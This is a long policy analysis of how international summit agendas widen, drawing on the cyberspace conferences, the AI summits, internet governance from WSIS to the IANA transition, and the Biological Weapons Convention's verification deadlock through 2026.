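The Netherlands spent two years preparing the fourth conference. According to IDSA, it set aside €15 million and helped to arrange 13 preparatory events around the world. The Dutch regrouped the old topics under three themes instead of six. The chair's statement of the Global Conference on Cyberspace (2015) still has eight subject headings, including internet governance, cyber crime and capacity building.

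The Dutch chair gave more space to the founding subject, peace and security between states, than the theme titles suggest. Eleven of the statement's 54 paragraphs are about it, and some are specific. For example, delegates discussed a measure that states should not conduct or knowingly support activity meant to stop civilian computer emergency teams from responding to an incident. Another eight paragraphs are about freedom and privacy.

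The main Dutch contribution was a new organisation, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), which matches countries that lack cyber skills with governments and companies that can help. Its 42 founding members were 29 countries, seven companies and six intergovernmental organisations. IDSA reports that the forum was originally meant to support the British centre, but the Netherlands made it a Dutch-led body based in The Hague. In *Global Forum on Cyber Expertise Stationed in The Hague* (2015), the HSD Foundation welcomed the news as further evidence that the city was the "cyber security capital of Europe".

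The forum fits Tallberg's account of a host that serves everyone's interests and its own at once. Poorer countries gained a source of help, and the Dutch gained the headquarters. The forum was also easy to agree on, because no state had to give up any cyber operation to join. *The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise* (2015), a blog post from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, predicted that the forum would aim at "low-hanging fruit".

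The Dutch also tried to influence later hosts. In their statement, they encouraged keeping "Freedom and Privacy" as a theme and holding a civil society meeting before each conference, and they welcomed Mexico's willingness to host next. Mexico later withdrew, and India took its place. Indian officials had not yet fixed a date or venue when GFCE's *India will host fifth GCCS in 2017* announced the change.

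### New Delhi

India titled its conference "cyber4all" and named the four themes cyber4growth, cyber4digitalinclusion, cyber4security and cyber4diplomacy. It dropped "Freedom and Privacy" as a theme. The emphasis on inclusion appealed to governments that had played little part before. *GCCS2017* (2017), an assessment by Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that attended, counted 26 ministers and noted interest from developing countries.

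The IT minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, also said he wanted to show how India's digital economy was becoming "a beacon for development to the rest of the world", according to Estrade's *World's Largest Conference on Cyber Space*. The conference noted "with satisfaction" the national programmes Digital India, Skill India, Start-up India and Stand-up India, according to the Government of India's *GCCS 2017* (2017), an official summary of the chair's statement. Norms of responsible state behaviour, the subject for which Britain had started the series, take up part of one paragraph out of sixteen.

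Global Partners Digital found no reference to human rights in the chair's statement. Only one panel dealt explicitly with freedom online, and its topic was whether a free and open internet was possible. By official figures, 5 percent of participants came from universities and civil society. EFF, an American digital rights group, said it was one of "a small handful" of nonprofit organisations invited. However, Kolkman (2017), in *Reflections on a Global and Cyber heavy week at GCCS and GFCE*, listed the trusted setting that closed meetings give governments as one of their strengths.

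Indian officials had planned to issue a "Delhi Declaration" on behalf of all the participants, and they sent a draft to some of the governments. Digital Watch's *Unpacking the Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (2017), a report of a discussion held a month later, explains that the governments could not reach consensus, so India issued only a chair's statement. That statement did not need anyone else's approval, so India could praise its own programmes and leave out human rights. Formally, at least, the omission was India's choice and not a concession to win signatures.

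Another host might also have avoided norms that year, because the UN talks on them had collapsed a few months earlier. But the collapse does not explain the praise of Indian programmes. In the December discussion, Sunil Abraham, then director of an Indian internet research centre, said he was disappointed that his government had presented its plans for online public services instead of its cyber security agenda.

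### What outlived the conferences

Global Partners Digital expected the next conference in 2019 but could not name a host, and no sixth conference followed. In the December discussion, Kaja Ciglic of Microsoft had said that a new government took over every two years with little handover from the last, and that the series was in danger of becoming "just another conference talking about everything Internet". Her first point matches the discontinuity that Tallberg expects from rotation. The wide agenda is harder to establish as a cause of the series' end, because it had been nearly as wide in 2011, when ministers were eager to come.

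The GFCE is still active, and in December 2025 it announced an implementation plan for 2025 to 2027. It had its own members and base, so it did not need a government to volunteer as host every two years. Its history also shows that a host can build on a topic the previous host added. According to GFCE's *Working towards a global cyber capacity building agenda in 2017* (2017), capacity building joined the agenda in Seoul and was given a structure in The Hague. The summit series created no structure for the norms that Britain had wanted to discuss, and countries continued to negotiate those mainly in the UN groups.

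### What the AI hosts wanted

Hosts of the AI summits have been just as open about their interests, beginning with Britain. In June 2023, five months before the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". National ambition does not always widen an agenda, and Sunak's goal favoured a narrow one because Britain hoped to lead on safety.

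France wanted to attract data centres and AI companies. On the evening before the Paris summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment in AI in France. The largest share, between €30 billion and €50 billion, was due to come from the United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 summit. At the Paris summit, Macron advertised French electricity to investors with the phrase "plug, baby, plug", a play on Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also announced a plan there to mobilise €200 billion for AI across the European Union.

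The sums pledged in New Delhi a year later were larger. Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, promised about $110 billion over seven years, and its rival Adani promised $100 billion by 2035. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the total infrastructure pledges at more than $250 billion. Prime Minister Narendra Modi invited companies to "design and develop in India". All these pledges are spread over many years, and companies would have spent some of the money anyway, so the figures are better evidence of what the hosts wanted to advertise than of what the summits caused.

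India also wanted to speak for developing countries. As co-chair in Paris, Modi had said that governing AI was also about "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South". His government then promoted the New Delhi meeting as the first in the series to take place there. This aim encourages a host to focus on skills, access to computing power and local languages, while the search for investment encourages a focus on growth. Neither aim gives a host much reason to dwell on catastrophic misuse, and a country seeking data centres has some reason to avoid alarming investors.

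Britain, South Korea and India hosted summits in both series, in that order, which allows a rough check on whether the host makes the difference. Britain opened each series with a security problem. South Korea kept most of the agenda it inherited each time, adding capacity building in 2013 and innovation and inclusivity in 2024. India reorganized the agenda around growth and inclusion both times. Its 2017 closing text also dropped human rights, which the Dutch had stressed, and its 2026 text restored nothing on severe risks, which the Paris text had already left out. The governments in London and Seoul had changed between their two summits, though Modi led India both times.

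The check has a weakness, because India hosted late in both series, when interest in the original subject might have faded under any host. Fading interest might account for the loss of a topic, but it does not explain why similar topics took its place at Indian summits nine years apart.

### Korea and its British co-host

South Korea co-hosted the 2024 AI summit with Britain, which had designed the previous one and wanted its work on safety to continue. Tallberg mentions co-chairs as one way for governments to limit a chair's freedom, since each co-chair has an incentive to watch the other. The result in Seoul is consistent with this, as President Yoon got his wider agenda but safety still came first in the ministers' statement. British officials may have kept safety from being dropped, but they did not stop new subjects from being added.

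South Korea's record as sole host weakens this explanation. It kept the inherited themes in 2013 without a co-host, so it might have kept safety in 2024 without British help. It also had little time to build a different agenda, because the 2024 summit came less than seven months after Bletchley. The final texts don't show which of these causes kept safety on the agenda, but the drafts that the two governments exchanged might.

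The result was clearer in Paris. France also had a co-chair, India, but India shared its interest in a broad agenda and had no stake in the Bletchley programme. Neither country had much reason to defend the passages on severe risks, which disappeared.

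## What happens to an agenda when more countries and groups take part?

Each country or group that joins a summit brings its own priorities. A government with little computing power may care more about access to AI than about its misuse, and a digital rights group may care most about surveillance. Organisers who want a text that everyone accepts must offer something to each participant whose consent they need, and they often do this by adding a topic that participant cares about to the agenda.

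### How an added topic can rescue a deal

Suppose state A wants a limit on a dangerous technology. A would gain 10 from the limit and state B would lose 4, perhaps because B's companies would have to drop a profitable product. B refuses, although the two states together would gain 6. A then offers B access to the technology for peaceful uses. B would gain 6 from this access and A would lose 5.

| Deal | Gain to A | Gain to B |
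|---|---|---|
| Limit alone | +10 | −4 |
| Access alone | −5 | +6 |
| Limit and access together | +5 | +2 |

B would block the first deal and A would block the second, but both prefer the combined deal to nothing. Political scientists use the term issue linkage for joining separate topics in one bargain so that each side gains on something it values. The added topic does not have to be worthwhile in itself. If access lowered A's payoff by 8 and raised B's by only 5, it would reduce their combined payoff by 3, yet the package would still leave A with +2 and B with +1. A topic can therefore be added to an agenda because some government needs persuading, whatever the topic's merits.

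Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, examined what happens when negotiators change the issues or the parties. His analysis centres on the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every side prefers to no deal. An extra issue can create or enlarge this zone, but it can also shrink or destroy it, or help a powerful party make a one-sided gain.

Extra parties can have any of these effects too, and sometimes they help without asking for a new topic. Sebenius gives the case of an owner selling a risky business to a buyer who dislikes risk even more. Say the business is worth 100 on average, the owner would accept a guaranteed 90, and the buyer would pay at most 80, so no sale is possible. If the buyer brings in three equally risk-averse partners and they split the business evenly, the total discount they demand for risk falls from 20 to 5. Together they can pay up to 95, which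 is more than the owner's minimum.

Politicians also link topics because they come to see them differently. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, argued that governments redefine issues as their knowledge and goals change, and distinguished three kinds of linkage:

- **Tactical linkage** joins unrelated topics for bargaining leverage.
- **Fragmented linkage** holds together a coalition whose members share a goal but are unsure how to reach it.
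- **Substantive linkage** rests on shared knowledge that the problems affect one another and need a joint solution.

Only substantive linkage means that negotiators have come to understand the problem better. To detect a real redefinition, Haas compared how the parties described the items before a session with how they grouped them during it, then checked whether all the parties were moving towards some core concept.

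### What each extra topic costs

A newcomer with a veto can undo the parts of a bargain that the others settled without it. In the example, state C now joins, and its consent is necessary. The limit leaves C worse off by 1, and C wants a training programme that is worth 3 to C and reduces A's gain from 5 to 2. A can still accept this. Then state D joins with the same loss and the same demand. Meeting both demands would leave A with −1, so A leaves the talks, and B loses a deal it had already accepted.

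This result depends on the limit being worth 10 to A no matter who joins. If C could build the dangerous technology itself, a limit that bound C would be worth more to A, and A could offer more for C's signature. So whether adding participants helps depends on how much each newcomer's compliance matters to the original problem.

Adding topics also makes negotiations take longer. The number of possible trades between pairs of topics rises from one with two topics to 21 with seven. The UN talks on the law of the sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982, treated passage through straits, fishing and seabed mining as a single package. Negotiators had finished the navigation parts by 1977, but the convention took five more years, largely because of the rules on mining.

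Haas thought this package "premature" and saw it as a strategy of weaker countries. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post that quotes the passage, calls the judgement "really wrong". The later record is mixed. Most countries have joined the convention, which has been in force since 1994, but the United States objected to the mining rules in 1982 and has still not joined.

Climate talks provide more systematic evidence. Jepsen (2013), in *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed*, studied 25 cases in which governments linked issues such as emissions, finance, technology transfer and adaptation to a warmer climate. The cases came from the negotiations that led to the Framework Convention on Climate Change, the Kyoto Protocol and the Copenhagen Accord. Optimists expected linkage to produce package deals, while pessimists expected parties to hide information, switch between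 topics without settling them, and block progress on one topic to get their way on another. Jepsen found that negotiators could craft packages, but only when there were potential gains to exchange, leadership, and a process the parties accepted as legitimate. Even then, they spent more time and effort than they needed to.

The hosts of an AI summit advertise how many endorsers its text has. This gives them a reason to accommodate reluctant governments almost as if each had a veto over the text, though none does.

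### From domain names to the information society

Internet governance is a good test of the mechanism because a very large group of participants took up a narrow dispute. The dispute was about the domain name system, which translates names such as "bbc.co.uk" into the numbers that computers use to find one another. The system's root zone file is a master list of endings such as .com and .uk. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, managed the system under agreements with the US Department of Commerce, and the American government had to authorise changes to the root zone file. Other governments objected to one state controlling something they all relied on.

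The argument reached its peak at the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in two stages, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. The summit aimed to spread the benefits of information technology to poorer countries, so its agenda was wide from the start. The European Commission's *Towards a Global Partnership in the Information Society* describes the Geneva stage as covering everything "from infrastructures to media pluralism", with internet governance and finance left for Tunis.

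In Geneva the governments disagreed about whether the existing institutions were suitable, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a group to prepare for later negotiations. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had 40 members from governments, business and civil society, taking part as equals and in a personal capacity. They agreed to "not exclude any potentially relevant issue". They defined internet governance as the shared principles, rules, procedures and programmes that "shape the evolution and use of the Internet", which covers almost any public policy that involves the Internet.

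The group listed 13 priorities. American control of the root zone came first, and two more concerned domain names and numerical addresses. The other ten included spam, consumer rights, privacy, freedom of expression and intellectual property. Some clearly came from the experience of poorer countries. Internet providers far from the main international cables, for example, had to pay the full cost of connecting to them, and speakers of many languages could not use their own scripts in domain names.

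The members agreed to recommend a new forum but could not agree on oversight, so they presented four options for it. One was a UN council of governments that would take over the American role. Another was to create no oversight body. The third was an international council for questions involving national interests, and the last was three new bodies for policy, technical management and discussion.

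Some established participants also favoured a broad definition. ICANN "strongly" supported the working group's view that internet governance included more than names and addresses, and added that most of the other issues lay outside its own scope. Canada wanted to separate the broad policy issues from the management of core resources, according to the WSIS Executive Secretariat's *Compilation of Comments Received on the Report of the Working Group* (2005). By contrast, European Union ministers had named the domain name system, numerical addresses and root servers as the main issues in the debate, according to a position paper on the ITU website. Shortly before the group reported, the United States had said it would not give up control of the root zone file, according to CircleID's *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report*.

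### The bargain in Tunis

More than 19,000 people from 174 countries came to Tunis. In WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), governments adopted the working group's definition word for word. They accepted that "all governments should have an equal role and responsibility" in international internet governance, and called for "enhanced cooperation" to help them carry it out. They also created the Internet Governance Forum, but gave it no oversight function.

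CircleID's *Notes from Tunis*, which a participant wrote about half an hour after the talks ended, reports that the United States and ICANN kept control of the most important parts of the domain name system. It says the argument over that control would continue under the UN, along with "a surprisingly broader governance agenda". American officials at the closing press conference were pleased to have kept control, and spoke warmly of the Forum as a place to discuss spam, identity theft and consumer protection.

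The outcome resembles issue linkage, but the new topics helped make the existing arrangement acceptable to its critics rather than securing a new limit on anything. They also required little of the United States, because most of the promises on them were soft. Governments called for strategies, studies and commercial negotiation on connection charges, and they welcomed a Digital Solidarity Fund with voluntary contributions.

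By Haas's test, the redefinition in Tunis was only partial. Governments grouped domain names, spam, languages and access under a larger heading and accepted a common definition, but they did not agree on who should decide. China and the United States could both endorse the definition because it gives roles to governments, companies and civil society without ranking them.

### What the Forum did with an open agenda

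The Internet Governance Forum's mandate let it discuss nearly anything from the start, so the number of themes at its annual meetings depends mostly on how the organisers group them. A list the Forum published for its first 12 meetings better shows which subjects received main sessions.

| Meeting | Themes | Main session on core internet resources or their oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Athens, 2006 | 5 | No |
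| Rio de Janeiro, 2007 | 6 | Yes |
| Hyderabad, 2008 | 3 | Yes |
| Sharm El Sheikh, 2009 | 7 | Yes |
| Vilnius, 2010 | 7 | Yes |
| Nairobi, 2011 | 6 | Yes |
| Baku, 2012 | 6 | Yes |
| Bali, 2013 | 5 | No |
| Istanbul, 2014 | 8 | Yes |
| João Pessoa, 2015 | 8 | No |
| Jalisco, 2016 | 8 | No |
| Geneva, 2017 | 8 | No |

The first meeting drew over 1,500 people, by IP Justice's account. Its themes were openness, security, diversity and access, plus emerging issues, and they left out the question that had almost caused the Tunis talks to fail. That question was listed first among the themes in Rio a year later and had a main session at each of the next five meetings. After Istanbul it remained a theme but lost its main session, while subjects such as gender, trade agreements and digital work gained one.

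New technologies have also joined the agenda. The 2017 programme combined artificial intelligence, blockchain, virtual reality and "fakenews" in a single theme. The 2026 meeting, in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December, is titled "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence", and the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026* advertises more than 9,000 participants and 250 sessions. When the organisers asked the public for themes, AI was the most popular subject, with 19.9 percent of the selections against 13.2 percent for cybersecurity and trust. About 36 percent of the submissions came from Africa and 26 percent from Asia and the Pacific, while only 16 percent came from governments, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026 Call for Thematic Input*.

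Africans contributed the most submissions and AI was the top choice, so these figures do not support the simple claim that poorer countries shift meetings from advanced technology towards basic access. But the published summary does not break down the choices by region, and "AI" could mean anything from job losses to loss of control.

The organisers have tried to narrow the work between meetings. For 2026 they merged two kinds of working group into four policy networks, on AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and open digital infrastructure (Internet Governance Forum, *Words to action*, 2026).

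### Where governments and engineers settled the oversight dispute

In March 2014 the US Department of Commerce said it would give up its role in the domain name system if ICANN's participants could agree on a replacement. It ruled out any plan that would put governments or an intergovernmental organisation in charge. ICANN brought together the engineers, registries, companies, civil society groups and government representatives who already worked on names and numbers. They sent the department a plan in March 2016, and its contract with ICANN expired on 1 October that year. ICANN became answerable to its participants, with governments in an advisory role.

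The Forum held a main session on the subject in Istanbul in 2014 but decided nothing. ICANN's process had a narrower question, a contract with an expiry date, and participants who would have to run whatever system they designed. The US government was also willing to give up its oversight role, which probably mattered most. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 had made that role harder to defend. No forum, broad or narrow, could have settled the matter without the US government's agreement.

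The Forum may still have helped by keeping the argument open. It gave critics of American control a reason to accept the Tunis text, and the addition of the subject in Rio suggests that the organisers could not keep an unwelcome question off the programme for long. For years, officials, engineers and activists who disagreed about oversight met in the same rooms. Some later worked on the transfer, which may have been easier because they already knew one another.

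The evidence for this is circumstantial. Nobody can know how the dispute would have developed without the Forum, and other factors are enough to explain the American decision. The clearest point in the Forum's favour is that a decade of broad discussion did not stop a specialised body from settling the question once a settlement was possible. The Forum's mandate helped, because governments had agreed in Tunis that it would not replace existing institutions.

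The transfer also did not settle a wider disagreement. *The Road to WSIS+20*, Komaitis and Esterhuysen's survey of 16 governments' positions in 2025, reports that China still wanted states to have the central role in running the internet and that Russia considered the internet's global architecture biased. India supported the existing model but complained about the lack of progress on enhanced cooperation.

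### The reviews of 2015 and 2025

The UN reviewed the summit's results after ten years and again after twenty. In December 2015 the General Assembly extended the Forum's mandate for ten years but changed little else. It also asked for a working group to develop recommendations on enhanced cooperation, which governments had first promised ten years earlier. The group finished in early 2018 without agreeing on any recommendations.

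The second review ended with resolution 80/173, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). Governments made the Forum permanent and reaffirmed the 2005 definition of internet governance. But the resolution has only 16 paragraphs on internet governance, compared with 54 in the Tunis Agenda, which is of similar length. The resolution also has sections on AI, data governance and the environment, including energy and water use, electronic waste and the mining of scarce minerals.

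Much of the resolution matches what individual governments had wanted. According to Komaitis and Esterhuysen, Britain wanted attention to the environmental effects of digital technology, Brazil was interested in the integrity of information, India in publicly provided digital systems and local languages, and Switzerland in gender. All these subjects are in the final text. This fits the idea that each participant adds a priority, rich countries as readily as poor ones, though it does not prove who put the subjects there.

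The European Union was an exception. It opposed any additions to the action lines, the list of work areas that governments agreed in Geneva in 2003. It succeeded on that point. Governments reaffirmed the action lines and added new subjects elsewhere in the resolution, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote.

A longer agenda does not necessarily help the countries it was extended to benefit. Governments acknowledged in the resolution that a lack of money and expertise, along with poor connections, keeps many developing countries from participating fully in negotiations. Every added subject needs another specialist, and a small delegation may have only one or two people to cover the whole agenda. Even Brazilian officials, whose country has far more diplomats than most, mentioned capacity problems and a rushed timetable before the 2025 review.

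### The case for a larger circle, and AI safety's record

The strongest practical argument for inclusion is that people who are absent cannot report the harms they see. Engineers in rich countries, for example, had little reason to notice connection charges that only distant providers paid. Similarly, an AI model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in a language its developers tested less. The companies' promise in New Delhi to test models in under-represented languages can therefore improve safety as well as access.

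Another argument for wider participation is legitimacy. Governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write, and the people a meeting leaves out may soon be most of the people its decisions affect. The working group wrote in 2005 that most future growth of the internet would be in developing countries. About 15 percent of the world's population was online that year, compared with 74 percent in 2025.

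Countries that feel excluded can also turn to another forum. In December 2012, some states sought more government power over the internet at an ITU treaty conference in Dubai. Eighty-nine countries signed the resulting treaty, while 55, including the United States and Britain, did not. The states seeking more government power had been free to attend the Internet Governance Forum for six years, but it offered them only discussion, and they wanted a say in decisions. Inclusion therefore prevents rival forums only if the newcomers gain some influence.

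AI may be following the same course. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. British and South Korean organisers had admitted China to only part of their summits, but China had other reasons for the proposal, including its wish to lead on AI among developing countries.

Researchers from developing countries have criticised the AI safety field for leaving them out. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer (*India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, 2026) that mainstream discussions of AI safety had not been "adequately inclusive of global south expertise". Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a policy organisation, called the field's record on this a flaw. Adams and partners from groups such as Digital Futures Lab and ITS Rio planned to launch a Global South Research Network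 on AI Safety at the New Delhi summit. Their complaint is about who works on AI safety and whose conditions the research considers, which is not a reason to drop severe risks from an agenda.

The opposing argument is about incentives. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, wrote that only the United States and China could develop frontier models, and that most developing countries were understandably more worried about access than about catastrophe. Velasco, who called the New Delhi summit's agenda "very ambitious", asked why an AI superpower would discuss national security with countries that do not build advanced systems. She thought that discussing the details of a model that had behaved dangerously inside a particular facility required a smaller meeting.

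How many countries a summit needs depends on which risk it is meant to reduce. A limit on training the most powerful models requires the consent of the few governments that host their developers, and giving more governments a veto makes agreement harder without making the limit much more effective. But when developers publish a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, anyone with suitable computers can run it. Preventing a biological attack assisted by such a model would require police, laboratories and data centres in many countries to cooperate, and their governments may reasonably ask for something in return.

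## Do meetings add topics because the central question is blocked?

Governments that cannot agree on the hardest question in their field often have reasons to keep meeting. Meetings keep their experts in touch, and no government wants to be blamed for ending the process. According to the deadlock hypothesis, these governments then fill the agenda with subjects on which they can agree. The deadlock would therefore change the agenda regardless of who hosts the meetings or how many countries attend.

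If meetings add topics because the central question is blocked, the new topics should appear after the deadlock begins, the state that caused it should accept them, and the original question should return once that state's opposition eases. The Biological Weapons Convention is a good test case because its members always meet in Geneva, so no host government picks the themes, and its consensus rule lets one member block all the others. Deadlock does not change every agenda. The UN talks on cyber norms kept almost the same one after a round failed in 2017.

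### A ban without inspectors

The convention bans all biological agents, except in types and amounts justified by peaceful purposes. Much of what members later discussed falls under three other articles. Article IV requires each member to enforce the ban on its own territory, Article VII commits members to help any member endangered by a violation, and Article X commits them to cooperate on the peaceful uses of biology.

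Nobody checks whether members of the Biological Weapons Convention comply with it. Kelle (2011), in *The BWC Intersessional Process*, noted that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare relevant sites and accept inspections, while the biological treaty requires neither. This made it easier for the Soviet Union to run a large secret biological weapons programme after joining, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992.

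Since 1987, members have exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories and disease outbreaks as "confidence-building measures". This is a political commitment and is not legally binding. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, call the measures a promising tool held back by low participation, doubts about accuracy and restricted access to many declarations.

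### The protocol that the United States rejected

In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty, in a body called the Ad Hoc Group. The protocol would have required them to declare certain facilities and accept visits to them. After six and a half years and 23 sessions, the group had a 343-page text full of brackets marking disagreements. The Hungarian chair, Tibor Tóth, then wrote a 218-page compromise to replace it. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) contains his full speech.

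Mahley mainly argued that inspections suited to chemical weapons would not work for biological ones. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants, so inspectors can visit all of them regularly, and a plant missing from the declarations is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could switch to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands.

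The protocol would therefore have covered an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of those sites. Most visits would have been in the countries least likely to be making weapons, because those countries had the most biological industry. Mahley also said that visits would expose American defence research and trade secrets, a worry the drug industry shared.

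This is a good argument against expecting inspectors to find a hidden programme, but a weaker one for having no system at all, because a false declaration would have given other governments something specific to challenge. An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger (*BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*) that the United States was the only country at the session that did not support the protocol. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion, but Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, wrote that it would have "embraced" the protocol.

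The talks already had a wide agenda before they collapsed. Some governments wanted the protocol to give them easier access to biotechnology. Mahley quoted one demand that "parallel export control regimes" be dissolved once the protocol took effect. This probably meant the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate limits on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. Mahley replied that the convention was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty". The deadlock hypothesis cannot explain these trade demands, because they came before the deadlock and were one of the reasons the United States rejected the text.

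According to Whitehair and Brugger, delegates could not even agree on a report of the session because they were divided over whether it should blame the United States. But at a press conference after his speech, Mahley had already mentioned some alternatives, including codes of ethics for people who work in biology and a better international response to disease outbreaks. Both later became subjects of the treaty's yearly meetings.

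### Topics that the United States could accept

The members' five-yearly review conference opened in November 2001. On its last day the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and Tóth, who was presiding, suspended the conference for a year. Chevrier (2002), in *Waiting for Godot or Saving The Show*, reports that in September 2002 the United States shocked its allies by asking that the resumed session last at most a day and decide only to meet again in 2006. Boyd (2002), in *BWC Review Conference Meets, Avoids Verification Issues*, reports that if other governments raised more subjects, American officials planned to name the countries they believed were violating the treaty.

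Tóth proposed a compromise under which members would meet every year from 2003 to 2005 on topics fixed in advance. The United States reportedly refused to allow any changes to the text. The 94 members present accepted it on 14 November 2002, mainly, Chevrier thought, because no delegation wanted to be blamed for a conference that produced nothing. The non-aligned countries, mostly developing states, said they were disappointed with the "limited nature" of the decision. According to the Arms Control Association, this was the first review conference that did not agree on a final declaration.

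The record so far fits the hypothesis well, since the governments kept meeting, dropped verification and took up other subjects. However, they did not choose those subjects simply because they were easy to agree on. Chevrier lists several matters that the new programme left out even though delegates had been close to agreement on them in 2001, including a French proposal on the yearly declarations that had broad support. The programme did include investigations of alleged attacks, on which the European Union, the United States and Iran had three competing approaches. All five topics came from a list the United States had proposed in November 2001, so American approval explains the choice better than general agreement does.

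The programme was also narrower than the negotiations it replaced, but the yearly meetings took on more topics over the next two decades, as the table shows.

| Period | Main subjects | Place of verification |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2001 | Protocol with declarations, visits and investigations; cooperation on peaceful biology | Central |
| 2003–2005 | National laws and security of dangerous pathogens; investigation of alleged attacks; disease surveillance; codes of conduct for scientists | None |
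| 2007–2010 | National laws and regional cooperation; laboratory safety, education and codes; capacity building for disease surveillance; assistance after an alleged attack | None |
| 2012–2015 | Cooperation and assistance; review of science and technology; national laws; yearly declarations; assistance after an attack | None |
| 2018–2021 | Cooperation; review of science and technology; national laws; assistance after an attack; institutional strengthening | Possible, under the last subject |
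| 2023–2026 | Seven topics, including compliance and verification | One of seven |

The first meetings required little of members. They had a mandate to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action", and Kelle pointed out that nobody had defined those terms. In 2003 they agreed on the value of reviewing their criminal laws and securing their collections of dangerous pathogens. In 2004 they discussed disease surveillance with the World Health Organization and its counterparts for food and animal health. In 2005 they recognised that codes of conduct "voluntarily adopted" by scientists could help.

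The 2006 review conference continued the meetings, added topics and gave the convention its first permanent staff, a support unit of three people. The 2011 conference made the review of science, cooperation and national laws standing items for every year. The 2016 conference could not agree on a new programme, and members did not settle one until their yearly meeting in 2017.

### The return of verification in 2022

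One of the five subjects agreed in 2017 was "institutional strengthening", a phrase vague enough for everyone to accept. Under it, members were to consider something more specific, "possible additional legal measures or other measures", in the words of a background paper's title (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2018). Governments that still wanted a binding agreement could discuss one there without reopening the old talks.

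American policy mattered more. In December 2009 the Obama administration also declined to revive the protocol, continuing an earlier administration's refusal. In November 2021 the Biden administration proposed an expert group to examine how to strengthen the convention, including how to increase confidence that members comply.

The ninth review conference set up such a working group in December 2022 and opened it to all members. Its mandate, quoted by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, is to "identify, examine and develop specific and effective measures", among them possible legal ones. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) lists its seven topics:

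- international cooperation and assistance
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness after an attack
- organisation, institutions and finance

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, later said it had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock" and put verification back on the agenda. The third prediction of the hypothesis holds, since verification returned soon after American opposition eased. But governments did not drop the subjects they had added during the deadlock.

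Delegates instead tied some of the topics together. The 2022 conference proposed two new permanent mechanisms, one to review science and one to organise cooperation and assistance. In August 2026 delegates reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on the two would mirror each other. This is the package deal that theorists of issue linkage describe. Governments that care most about keeping up with dangerous research get the science review, and those that care most about access to biotechnology get the cooperation mechanism.

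### The working group in 2025 and 2026

The group had 60 working days over four years for substantive talks. It meant to finish in December 2025, but the session ended on 12 December with only a procedural report, according to Richard Guthrie's *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025). Delegates had agreed on about half of a 29-page draft and had just reached the top of page 21. Guthrie, who has written daily reports on the treaty's meetings since 2006, singled out Iran for repeatedly proposing amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier sessions.

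Members met again in February 2026. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that roughly 60 percent of the text was agreed at the start of the week and 75 percent at the end, counting passages that delegates had accepted only informally. Members still disagreed over whether every verification measure must be legally binding. At the August session the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, split the remaining disputes among small groups, and the share of agreed text rose to 93.5 percent.

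These percentages overstate how close the group is to a deal. Members accept each passage provisionally and can withdraw their acceptance if they reject the whole document. The remaining text is also the hardest to agree on. One dispute is over economic sanctions and export controls, which CBW Events calls probably the most challenging issue, with positions that go back decades. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a commentary by an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also describes transfer controls as deeply contested. Other disputes are over who may contribute to a cooperation fund and whether the new bodies would also have to decide by consensus.

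On verification, by contrast, delegates had agreed on almost all the passages by the end of August. These passages only describe what a further group would discuss, so members would be committing to more talks about checking compliance but not to accepting any checks.

The United States, which rejected the protocol, has given mixed signals. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", as Responsible Statecraft reported. Russia endorsed the idea. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025), Fluegel urged the convention's members to use the unexpected political opening instead of analysing the details of the proposal. But at the working group in August 2026, American delegates raised questions about the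 words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. The yearly meeting of members that follows will set the dates of the tenth review conference in 2027, which is to receive the group's report and decide what to do with it. Meyer wants members to be able to put parts of the report into effect at once, because the review conference after that is not until 2032. Bencini warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

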